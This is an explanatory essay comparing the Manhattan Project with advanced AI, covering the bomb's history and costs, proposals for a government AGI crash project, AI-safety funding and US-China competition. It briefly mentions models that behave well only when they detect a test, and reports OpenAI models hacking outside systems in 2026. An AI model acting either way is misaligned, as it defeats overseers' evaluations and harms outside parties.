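# The Manhattan Project and nuclear weapons as an analogy for advanced AI

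## The Manhattan Project and how it became a comparison for AI

The Manhattan Project was the programme in which the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. People who develop, fund and regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often compare their field with it, and many base policy proposals on the comparison. Some want a government to take charge of AI in a secret crash programme, or to race for a lead over rival states. Others use the same history to argue for international control. Which of these lessons holds depends on what happened between 1938 and 1945, and on how alike the two cases are.

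Writers sometimes use "the Manhattan Project" to mean all American work on the bomb from 1939 onwards. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) reserves the name for the three years of full commitment, from September 1942 to August 1945. The narrower use suits a comparison better because the American effort before then was too small and slow to serve as a model.

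### From fission to Hiroshima

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and releases energy. The energy from one nucleus is tiny, so any practical use needs a chain reaction, where neutrons from one split nucleus split others. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had thought of this in 1933 and tried to keep the idea secret. After Hahn's discovery several other physicists had the same idea within about a week of one another, and in April 1939 a French team published measurements showing that fission frees enough neutrons to keep a chain reaction going. At the end of that month German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a project under the war office began immediately afterward.

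In August 1939, Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt, in a letter Einstein signed, that uranium might be used to make a new and extremely powerful kind of bomb. Roosevelt received the letter in October and set up a Uranium Committee, but progress stalled. Ord describes the committee as badly run and under-resourced. The whole American programme spent $15 million in the three years before the government fully committed to it.

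Meanwhile Britain got ahead. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists working there, calculated that a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235, the rarer of the two main forms of uranium, would need only a pound or two of the material. A French estimate from the year before was tens of tons. Frisch and Peierls's design relied on fast neutrons. The Americans had been thinking about slow ones, but a bomb that used them would fizzle because the heat of the reaction would push the uranium apart before much of it had split.

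A British government committee code-named MAUD took up the work, reported in July 1941 and sent a copy to the United States. When no reply came, Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, flew over to find out why. He learned that Lyman Briggs, the head of the American committee, had filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Oliphant told the physicist Ernest Lawrence what was in it, and they pressed the case in Washington.

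The government fully committed to the project in September 1942, when Leslie Groves, an Army officer, took charge and the project received a high priority rating for scarce materials. Over the next three years the government spent more than a hundred times what it had spent in the previous three. Robert Oppenheimer ran the secret laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs. On 16 July 1945 he conducted the first trial detonation, the Trinity test (Michigan Public, 2023). American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. About 70,000 people died in Hiroshima at once and about 140,000 within five months; the toll in Nagasaki was about 60% as high. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August, just over six and a half years after Hahn's discovery.

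### Where the money went

Ord puts the cost of the American programme at $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4% of GDP. Employment peaked in June of that year at a little over 125,000 people, almost one in every thousand Americans. Because so many quit, around 500,000 people worked on the project in all. This was a large commitment to a weapon that nobody had yet shown to work, but a small part of the war effort. The total cost equalled about nine days of American war spending, and the country spent three times as much on tanks.

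| Item | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium separation) | 60% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium production) | 20% |
| Special operating materials | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Bombers and training | 4% |
| Government overhead | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 1% |

All of the scientific work, at Los Alamos and elsewhere, thus came to 8% of the total cost. Most of the money went to the industrial task of separating uranium isotopes. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two are chemically identical, so no chemical process can separate them. Every separation method had to rely on the difference in their masses, which is about 1%.

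In gaseous diffusion, pumps force a uranium gas through porous barriers that lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Each barrier enriches the gas very slightly, so the plant needs an enormous number of them in sequence. Electromagnetic separation bends a beam of charged uranium atoms in a magnetic field, and the lighter atoms curve more sharply. This gives a purer product, but each machine makes only minute quantities, so the project had to build a great many of them. The two plants together took half the project's budget, and construction made up 89% of the diffusion plant's cost.

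Once the uranium-235 had been produced, the bomb was fairly simple to build. An explosive charge fired one piece of uranium down a barrel into another. Plutonium was easier to obtain, because reactors make it out of uranium-238 and ordinary chemistry can then extract it, which is why Hanford cost so much less than Oak Ridge. But plutonium reacts too early in a gun-type bomb, so the scientists at Los Alamos had to work out how to crush a ball of it inwards with precisely shaped explosives. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. The MAUD committee's early estimate for a separation plant was $20 million, but the American ones cost more than 40 times that.

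### The same share of GDP today

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that the Manhattan Project's peak spending, 0.4% of GDP, was equivalent to about $122 billion a year as of July 2025. The equivalent for late 2026 is probably nearer $130 billion, because prices have risen and the American economy has grown, at a real annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026).

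The AI companies Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which now includes the AI developer xAI) expect combined capital spending of up to $828 billion in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That is more than six times the Manhattan Project's peak rate of spending, and Meta's share alone, up to $145 billion, exceeds that rate. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will together spend nearly three times what they spent two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

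The $828 billion figure overstates AI investment, however, because it covers everything that these companies build worldwide, including Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's rockets. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) gives a narrower estimate of about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, counting only AI data centres, chips and networking equipment inside the United States. This estimate is also approximate, because Epoch AI, the research group that published it, attributes to AI all business spending on computers above the 2015 to 2022 trend, which may include some ordinary office computing. Still, 0.8% is twice the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP and level with the Apollo Moon programme's peak. The entire Manhattan Project cost about 0.75% of one year's GDP, so at this rate a single year of American AI investment exceeds it as a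 share of GDP.

A Manhattan Project for AI is not yet under way by Berg and Ho's criteria, which include more than share of GDP. The government would also have to initiate the project, and private computing resources would have to be combined in one effort. Neither has happened. The money belongs to rival companies that duplicate one another's work. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling existing resources, without any new spending, would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power.

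The source of the money also matters, because investors can slow an AI build-out in a way that no one could have slowed Oak Ridge. Groves had wartime government funding and did not need to show a return, whereas the technology companies do, and much of what they build serves paying customers. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that four of the five spent more on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in, and that the Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value in one day at the end of October, partly in response to this spending.

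Spending is also a poor measure of the hard part of the project. Ord separates "grind", the steady progress that money and labour can buy, from "insight", which depends on a few very able people. The Manhattan Project's scientists cost little, but they were scarce, and no government could have found many more of them before the war ended. Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States did on the bomb, but never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

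### How the comparison spread

AI researchers took up the bomb's history before most politicians did, and they learned it largely from one book, Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). The book had become required reading for some researchers by July 2023, according to Marketplace's *What our nuclear history can teach us about AI* (2023), an interview with the journalist Dylan Matthews. Matthews had seen a copy on a coffee table at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and an Oppenheimer sticker on an employee's laptop. This evidence is anecdotal, but the heads of AI companies were also making the comparison. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had told the *New York Times* that the Manhattan Project matched "the level of ambition we aspire to".

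Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* brought the comparison to a wider audience that same month. Rolling Stone UK's *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an ‘Oppenheimer moment’* reports Nolan's remark that leading AI researchers described their situation to him as their "Oppenheimer moment". The phrase usually means the point at which the makers of a technology grasp what it may do and ask what they owe the world. It was still in use in 2026, when Torenberg published *AI’s Oppenheimer Moment* on the website of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The essay opens with the film's scene of President Truman mocking Oppenheimer's remorse. Matthews thought the bomb's builders mostly felt remorse after Hiroshima, whereas AI developers worry as they build. This contrast is slightly too simple, since Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned Truman before the bomb was dropped.

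Public warnings gave the analogy more official standing. In 2023, prominent AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) describes how others followed, with Elon Musk calling AI much more dangerous than nuclear weapons and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposing an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 38-page essay about the "real danger" that superhuman AI could cause civilization-scale damage (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

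The obvious precedent for such warnings is the Einstein–Szilard letter, though it is less encouraging than its fame suggests. Einstein and Szilard wrote privately to President Roosevelt, who responded by setting up a committee and funding some early experiments. The stronger push came two years later from the MAUD report, a British technical study with numerical estimates, and from the physicist Mark Oliphant, who visited the United States and kept pressing the matter. The letter also did nothing to hold the technology back. Einstein and Szilard wanted the United States to look into a bomb because they feared a German one, and after the war Einstein said he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail. People who warn about AI today mostly want caution, so it is uncomfortable for them that this warning about a weapon's power slowly led to a programme to build it.

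### What researchers take from the nuclear case

By 2025 the comparison had a scholarly literature of its own. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz (2025) selected 43 works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She searched two large citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that combined AI with nuclear terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation", then checked the reference lists of the works she selected. She excluded works that did not discuss any nuclear case in enough depth, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing treaties to particular military uses of AI.

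Hatz sorts them by the problem that each addresses:

- The early development of a transformative technology. These studies concentrate on the years around 1945, on secrecy and on the first failed plans for international control.
- International security and strategy. Here researchers adapt Cold War ideas, for example by asking whether rivals could deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening each other's data centres.
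- International institutions and agreements. The IAEA is the favourite model and also the most criticized, because inspectors can count uranium far more easily than they can follow software.
- Domestic safety regulation. This newer and more hopeful group borrows from the licensing, liability and accident reporting of nuclear power.

Critics of the analogy usually point out that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, while a bomb has a single use, that private companies lead AI development, and that software is hard to detect. Hatz accepts these differences but denies that they settle whether the analogy is useful, because most writers who use it are not trying to copy a nuclear policy. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence and strategic stability to describe precisely how AI competition differs. Others draw warnings about what failed then or would fail now. The history also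 lends credibility to bolder proposals, since presidents and prime ministers once seriously considered plans to hand the most dangerous technology of their day to an international body.

The argument is persuasive about concepts but less so about warnings. As Hatz says, if a nuclear policy succeeded for reasons that do not apply to AI, the lesson is in that difference. But predicting that a nuclear failure would recur with AI requires as much similarity between the cases as predicting that a success would. Ord's inference from Soviet spying at Los Alamos to leaks from AI laboratories depends on those laboratories sharing whatever made Los Alamos leak.

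This history makes different kinds of bold plan look equally respectable, including a government crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about the full range of human cognitive work. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

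## The case for a government crash project to build AGI

In June 2024, five months before the Commission's recommendation, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays that brought the idea of a government AGI project into the mainstream. Its chapter *IV. The Project* forecasts that the US government will take charge of AGI development within about four years. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI had dismissed him that April, and he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays. The fund gave him a financial stake in AGI, though it is hard to see what his investors would gain from a state takeover.

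### Aschenbrenner's argument

He first argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, would probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. The rest of his argument depends on treating superintelligence primarily as a weapon rather than a product.

Rivals will try to steal such a weapon, and to do so they need only copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could keep out Chinese intelligence once the weights became its top target. Keeping it out would take strict vetting and constant monitoring of staff, guarded data centres and close help from American intelligence agencies. He thinks this reason alone requires a government project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report based on a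 year's work on how to secure such a programme, goes further and asserts that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. It also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure, and secrets did leak from the Army's own laboratory at Los Alamos.

Aschenbrenner also thinks a government should control AGI. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with the final say over the nuclear arsenal, and argues that only elected governments, with their courts and generals who refuse illegal orders, have a long record of keeping such power in check. He also expects rival companies to cut corners on safety, while a single project with a clear lead could pause for a few months if its tests looked worrying.

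These are reasons to want a government project, but Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a forecast that one will happen. He compares the coming years with early 2020, when American officials dismissed Covid and then, within weeks, shut down the country and spent trillions of dollars. In his account, the government likewise neglected its Uranium Committee at first, then committed fully to the bomb once most scientists agreed that it was possible. For AI, he expects frightening demonstrations and a sombre mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027. He predicts that the leading labs will then merge more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress will appropriate trillions for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site. He expects the project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028.

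He takes that outcome as given and recommends that the government start a couple of years early, put the project under Senate-confirmed officials, bring in allies, and offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they give up their own projects. A reader can accept either the forecast or the advice without the other, so someone who dreads a state AGI programme may still think one is coming.

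He has in mind something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture of AI labs, cloud companies and the government. The state would command the work without owning the firms, though he does not rule out nationalizing them. He admits that this would give private companies an unusually large role in building a weapon of mass destruction, since companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one.

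The Boeing comparison supports less of his case than he wants. The Pentagon buys bombers and keeps their designs secret, but it does not merge Boeing with its competitors or move the aircraft industry to the desert. Most of his worries also have smaller remedies, such as compulsory security standards or a law on who may deploy which systems. He answers that regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changed every week, though he allows that it might suit a world where AI develops more gradually. Much of his case therefore depends on how fast AI develops. If AI takes a decade to get from human level to superintelligence, Congress has time to try the smaller remedies first.

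### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The United States once put an entire technology under state control by law. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, and the following January the Army handed the Manhattan Project's plants and laboratories to a new Atomic Energy Commission run by five civilians. Under the Act, the government owned all fissile material (the uranium-235 and plutonium that sustain a chain reaction). It also owned nearly all the facilities for producing that material, which companies could run only as contractors.

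Officials normally make a document secret by deciding to classify it, but the Act made all data on the design of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material and the use of that material for power secret from the start, whoever produced it, until the Commission released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home, with no access to government files, could not lawfully have published it. In 1979 the government tried to enforce the rule against the magazine *The Progressive* and won a temporary ban on an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case when other publications printed similar material, so the higher courts never ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional.

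This was nationalization in both senses, ownership and command, and an AI version would have trouble with each. State ownership of fissile material worked because nobody can build a bomb without it and very few could make it. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points to reports of large-scale chip smuggling into China and to better algorithms that reduce the need for chips. Bomb designs have hardly any use outside bombs, but the methods behind a language model are also used in translation and medical software, so a "born secret" rule for AI would cover a good deal of ordinary computer science.

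Congress relaxed the government's nuclear monopoly once it wanted a civilian industry, letting private companies own reactors from 1954 and nuclear fuel from 1964.

### What officials have proposed to fund

American officials have used the name "Manhattan Project" for several plans, most of which have little to do with a secret AGI laboratory. The Commission's plan comes closest. Its report recommends that Congress fund a programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted in The Washington Times (2024). The programme would rely mostly on contracts. MeriTalk reports that Congress would let the executive branch sign broad multiyear deals with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give AI a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before any others. Groves obtained a similar priority for scarce materials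 in September 1942. The Commission named no budget, and its recommendation for AGI does not mention safety.

Three months later Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said at Oak Ridge, the wartime uranium site, that the country was "at the start of Manhattan Project 2". WPLN, Nashville's public radio station, reported that his department would promote nuclear energy at the site, mainly to power AI. Wright also took part in launching a working session there for more than 1,000 of the department's scientists and OpenAI employees, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab*. By September 2025 the office that cleans up old nuclear weapons sites was using the slogan too. In the Department of Energy's *‘Manhattan Project 2.0’* (2025), the office's acting head described "Manhattan Project 2.0" as winning the AI race and reviving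 nuclear power to fuel it. Under this version of the project, the government helps with electricity and leaves the companies to build the AI.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on 24 November 2025, has the most money behind it. The White House has linked it to the Manhattan Project, but it is designed to apply AI to science, not to produce AGI. It may well speed up research in physics or medicine. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as an effort by 15 federal agencies, industry, universities and the Energy Department's national laboratories. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI of any kind.) In July 2026 the agencies committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects, chosen from over 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). That is about $18 million a project, and the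 total is around 4% of what the Manhattan Project's peak year would cost today if it took the same share of the economy.

### A technology with many uses

Critics of a crash project usually first object that AI, unlike the bomb, is a general-purpose technology. AI Frontiers adds that even a crude, old atomic bomb transforms a country's strategic position, so what matters is whether a state has one. AI becomes more useful gradually as it improves, so a crash project to build it has no obvious end point.

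The objection challenges the inference from "AI matters to armies" to "the state must run AI development". Armies cannot fight without electricity, steel or computers, yet no government confined its electrical engineers to a secret site. Governments buy these things on the open market and keep the last stages of production secret, when ordinary inputs are made into a particular missile or submarine. If AI resembles electricity, the Pentagon can do the same with AI, and Aschenbrenner's premises would be true but his conclusion would not follow from them.

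He replies that nuclear technology had civilian uses too, but they came later. Boeing built the B-29, a bomber that cost more than the Manhattan Project, then other bombers, and eventually used what it had learned to build the 707 airliner. But AI's civilian uses have come first. Nobody was buying uranium-235 in 1942, whereas a government that moved the leading AI researchers to a secure site would take them away from products that people already use and pay for.

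The better reply is that superintelligence would differ from today's AI. A system that could design new weapons on its own would need no secret final stage, because anyone who stole it would get the weapons as well. AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence could give whoever built it first a lasting advantage, though it calls the concept ambiguous and unproven. The electricity argument is therefore strong against taking over today's AI industry but much weaker against controlling superintelligence. Officials would need a way to tell when AI had become superintelligent, and Aschenbrenner does not explain how they could.

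### Private money and private staff

The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), a *Financial Times* column in Arabic translation, argues that the Manhattan Project and AI differ mainly in their political economy. The Manhattan Project was state industrial policy, and it opened an era of government-funded science. AI grew out of Silicon Valley's search and advertising businesses, and technology companies paid for it with their own cash before turning to Wall Street.

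Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, offers a partial reply in *Putting [the Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* (2024), which describes the Manhattan Project as an early public-private partnership. The project did depend on companies. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and Union Carbide operated the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, so private involvement alone is no obstacle to a crash project. But DuPont worked for one customer, the government, which owned the plant and everything it produced, whereas OpenAI and Google own their models and can sell them to anyone the law allows.

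Private funding for AI has also reached the scale of the Manhattan Project since the debate began. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), Martin and Halina, two historians and philosophers of science, argued that AI lacked funding on that scale but thought it might get there worldwide over several decades. American companies passed that level within seven years. *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, by John-Clark Levin and Maas (2020), loosely defined a Manhattan-scale AGI effort as one with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, which would put it beyond private means. Ten times what the industry now spends on AI infrastructure in the United States would be about 8% of GDP, more than double the country's defence spending.

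So the state's money would add little, but its legal powers could help. It could compel rivals to pool their computers, which Berg and Ho found would multiply the largest project's computing power. It could also speed up permits for power stations and place staff under security rules. Buying the companies would be expensive. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that OpenAI was seeking funds in September 2026 at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. That is more than 4% of a year's GDP for one lab, while the entire Manhattan Project cost 0.75%.

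Staff may be harder to get than computers. Martin and Halina note that many of the best physicists had come to the United States as refugees from Europe in the 1930s, and that fear of Hitler then made them willing to work in isolation and secrecy. Most AI researchers joined private companies under very different terms, and a government cannot easily stop them from resigning.

### Whether anyone knows what to build

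Martin and Halina also raise a more fundamental objection, that AI researchers had no theory of intelligence comparable to the physics of fission and could not agree on what would count as AGI. By 1942, physicists understood fission well enough to define the task, which was to bring enough of the right material together quickly enough that it would explode. The remaining work was mostly engineering, and everyone at the Trinity test knew afterward that it had succeeded.

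Levin and Maas treat this objection as a question of timing. They borrow the term "surface area" for how readily a problem divides into parts that many people can work on at once. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics and would probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because no one knew what to spend the money on. Ten years later, it was clear that the work included enriching uranium, working the metal and shaping the explosives. Levin and Maas call this later stage the "runway", when a very large sum can bring the result forward by years. A government can also misjudge when a field has reached this stage. The Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative from 1983 to 1993, in pursuit of something like AGI, long before the science was ready.

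They propose six signs that a field has reached the runway:

- Researchers can name the sub-problems that would together add up to AGI.
- They can estimate how much performance a given amount of computing power, data or training time will buy.
- Progress depends more on equipment than on rare scientific talent.
- Several approaches can go ahead in parallel, so one failure does not stop the work.
- Tests give results quickly.
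- Well-informed companies and governments behave as if money would help.

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought AI had most likely not reached that point. They gave weight to the last sign, noting that no AI lab had secured even a few billion dollars a year. By that sign, AI has now reached it. The second sign has also grown stronger, since developers can predict fairly well how a model's error on its training task falls as they add computing power. Aschenbrenner based his timetable on extending such trends. They are a rule of thumb with no explanation behind them, which makes them a weaker guide than Frisch and Peierls's calculation, but engineers have often built machines before anyone could explain how they worked.

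AI still has no equivalent of the Trinity test, which showed that the bomb worked. Nobody can tell from a falling error rate which abilities will appear next, or when a model has become an AGI. Companies can tolerate this uncertainty because they sell whatever they have at each stage, but a government writing a contract for AGI would have to define it.

The objection that AGI lacks the theory a crash project would need has lost much of its force since 2020. This does not help the case for a state programme, because most of the signs that a crash project could now succeed are signs that private companies are already trying to build AGI.

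### Crash projects for AI safety

Some people want a Manhattan Project to make AI safe rather than to build AGI faster. In *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), the economist Samuel Hammond proposed that the leading labs disclose their plans to the government in confidence and do safety research together. The government would build secure, offline data centres where companies would have to train and test risky models, and outside scientists would get access to large models to study how they work. Actual public spending on AI safety has been far smaller than the Manhattan Project's. In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research, with about £15 million.

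More money would certainly pay for Hammond's data centres. It is less clear that it would produce alignment, meaning AI that reliably does what its developers intend. Levin and Maas's signs are a useful check. Alignment work can be done in parallel, because researchers can study a model's internal workings, train models to supervise other models and look for deception at the same time. But nobody has shown that solving all the known sub-problems would produce a safe superintelligence, and no curve relates spending to the reduction in danger. Feedback is quick for ordinary faults, but a test gives a false result when a model behaves well only because it detects the test.

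Aschenbrenner unintentionally gives an example when he imagines the leaders of The Project in a crisis, looking at ambiguous alignment measurements and unsure whether to delay the next training run. They have trillions of dollars but still cannot tell whether their system is safe. At present, a safety crash project would resemble nuclear physics in the mid-1930s, when it made sense to fund many small lines of research but not a single giant plant. Such a project could still be worth far more than £15 million.

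### The forecast in December 2026

Aschenbrenner's main predictions were that the labs would merge, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and the researchers would move to a secure site. None of this has happened. The leading developers are still rival private-sector companies, and several are publicly traded, including Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. But his forecast runs to the end of 2028, and he expected the change to come suddenly, so the lack of these events in 2026 is only weak evidence against it.

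The US government's response to alarming behaviour by AI systems matters more. He named autonomous hacking of critical systems as one kind of demonstration that might push the state to act. According to a *New York Times* report cited by Basu, OpenAI's models began hacking outside systems in 2026, during what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The government responded on 29 September with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding". The pact refers vaguely to future laws but contains no legal penalty.

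In early December the companies agreed to deadlines. Each is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and minimum standards for those controls are due a month later. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force that negotiated the dates, which is one detail that fits Aschenbrenner's picture. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a separate framework, finished by the government in August, under which companies may choose to submit advanced models for official testing up to 30 days before release.

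Politicians are now discussing public ownership of AI companies, in a form Aschenbrenner did not foresee. In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. A minority stake like this would give the state some of the profits but little control, whereas Aschenbrenner expected control without ownership. Adam Thierer opposed both approaches in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold, which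 is close to Aschenbrenner's argument about command.

The most forceful use of state power against an AI lab so far has pushed the lab away from the military. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on uses such as fully autonomous weapons. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found the label to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The next month a divided appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in excluding Anthropic's models from its supply chain on national security grounds (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Groves, by contrast, spent the war drawing every useful firm and physicist into the Manhattan Project.

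## Races, secrets and the four-year American monopoly

### The race with Germany

Fear of a German bomb drew many physicists into the Manhattan Project. That fear was reasonable in 1939, when the German war office had a uranium project months before Washington did. But in June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists advising him judged that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and would use up materials and workers that the arms industry needed. Germany kept only a modest research effort. The United States fully committed to building a bomb that September, three months after Germany had decided not to.

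The German research also went badly. Reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down, and a faulty measurement misled the Germans into ruling out graphite. That left heavy water, which came mainly from one plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. For most of the war the Germans arranged their uranium in layers. According to Ord, they first tried the more efficient lattice in February 1945, and it brought them very close to a chain reaction a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

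The Allies knew little of this. Ord finds it puzzling that they worked so hard to sabotage the heavy water plant yet hardly spied on the programme it supplied. An American mission code-named Alsos followed the advancing armies in search of German physicists and their papers, but only late in the war. In Strasbourg in November 1944, it found documents showing that Germany was far from having a bomb.

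Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. He was the only scientist to resign for that reason. Officials asked him not to tell his colleagues why, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. He later wrote that the most common reason others gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. He also recalled Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of 1944 the project had a huge staff and a new opponent in view, so work continued despite the news about Germany.

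The obvious advice for anyone worried about an AI race is to check whether the rival is racing before joining in. The United States again failed to do this in the late 1950s, when the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by about 1960. In 1961 American intelligence counted four, while the United States already had about 40 and kept building more.

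### Whether China is racing to AGI

Helen Toner, who runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, discussed whether the United States and China are racing to build AGI in September 2025 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization. Some evidence points to a race. Two of her colleagues, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, think China is pursuing both AGI and useful applications, contrary to the common view that it is concentrating on applications and has left AGI to the Americans. Toner thinks the Chinese company DeepSeek is fully committed to AGI, and she says Beijing has put hundreds of billions of dollars into its chip industry.

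But companies can race without their government. China's main AI campaign, "AI Plus", promotes the use of AI in sectors such as manufacturing and health care. Official documents are hard to interpret because Chinese has the same term for AGI and ordinary general-purpose AI. Toner sees no good evidence that China's leaders are pursuing AGI or superintelligence as the leading American companies are. In 2025 the Chinese government turned away Nvidia chips while the US government was debating whether to sell them. That would be odd if China were racing to build AGI, though Toner suspects it was a bargaining move.

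She prefers to say the two countries are competing rather than racing. A race has a finish line, and whoever crosses it second gets nothing. AI would have a finish line if the first system able to improve itself gained a permanent lead. If AI instead spreads gradually through many uses, a small lead at any given moment matters much less, and taking risks to gain it is harder to justify.

Toner estimated that Chinese models were six to 12 months behind, but a company can follow a competitor that closely for purely commercial reasons. Better evidence of a government race to AGI would be a sudden concentration of chips and power in one place, or leading researchers no longer publishing. Soviet physicists worked out that the Americans were building a bomb when well-known names disappeared from the journals. DeepSeek was still publishing its models openly when Toner spoke. On this evidence, a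 Chinese government race is possible but unproven, and it would be a poor basis for an American crash project. The Chinese government could still decide to race, and an American crash project might persuade it to.

### Szilard's campaign for silence

Szilard tried to keep nuclear physics secret before any government did. He had assigned his 1934 patent on the chain reaction to the British Navy to keep it from being published. When he heard about fission in January 1939, he planned to ask Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to keep quiet about what might follow, but a bad cold delayed him. Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Joliot-Curie refused, and his team published in March and April.

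Szilard later persuaded Fermi to withhold his finding that graphite works as a moderator, and stopped the physicist Louis Turner from publishing the idea of a plutonium bomb. Fermi's result would have shown the Germans their mistake about graphite, so it may have been the most valuable secret of the war. But a published result was not much use to people who did not know why it mattered. Soviet physicists had published a correct assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and, as Ord points out, the Germans apparently never noticed. The Soviets in turn missed an American paper of the same year on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, until their spies alerted them to plutonium three years later.

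Secrecy could also reveal information. In August 1945 Groves released an official history, the Smyth Report, to define what former employees could discuss. The first printing contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission stop the reaction. Officials cut the sentence from the second printing, but Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

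### What the spies were worth

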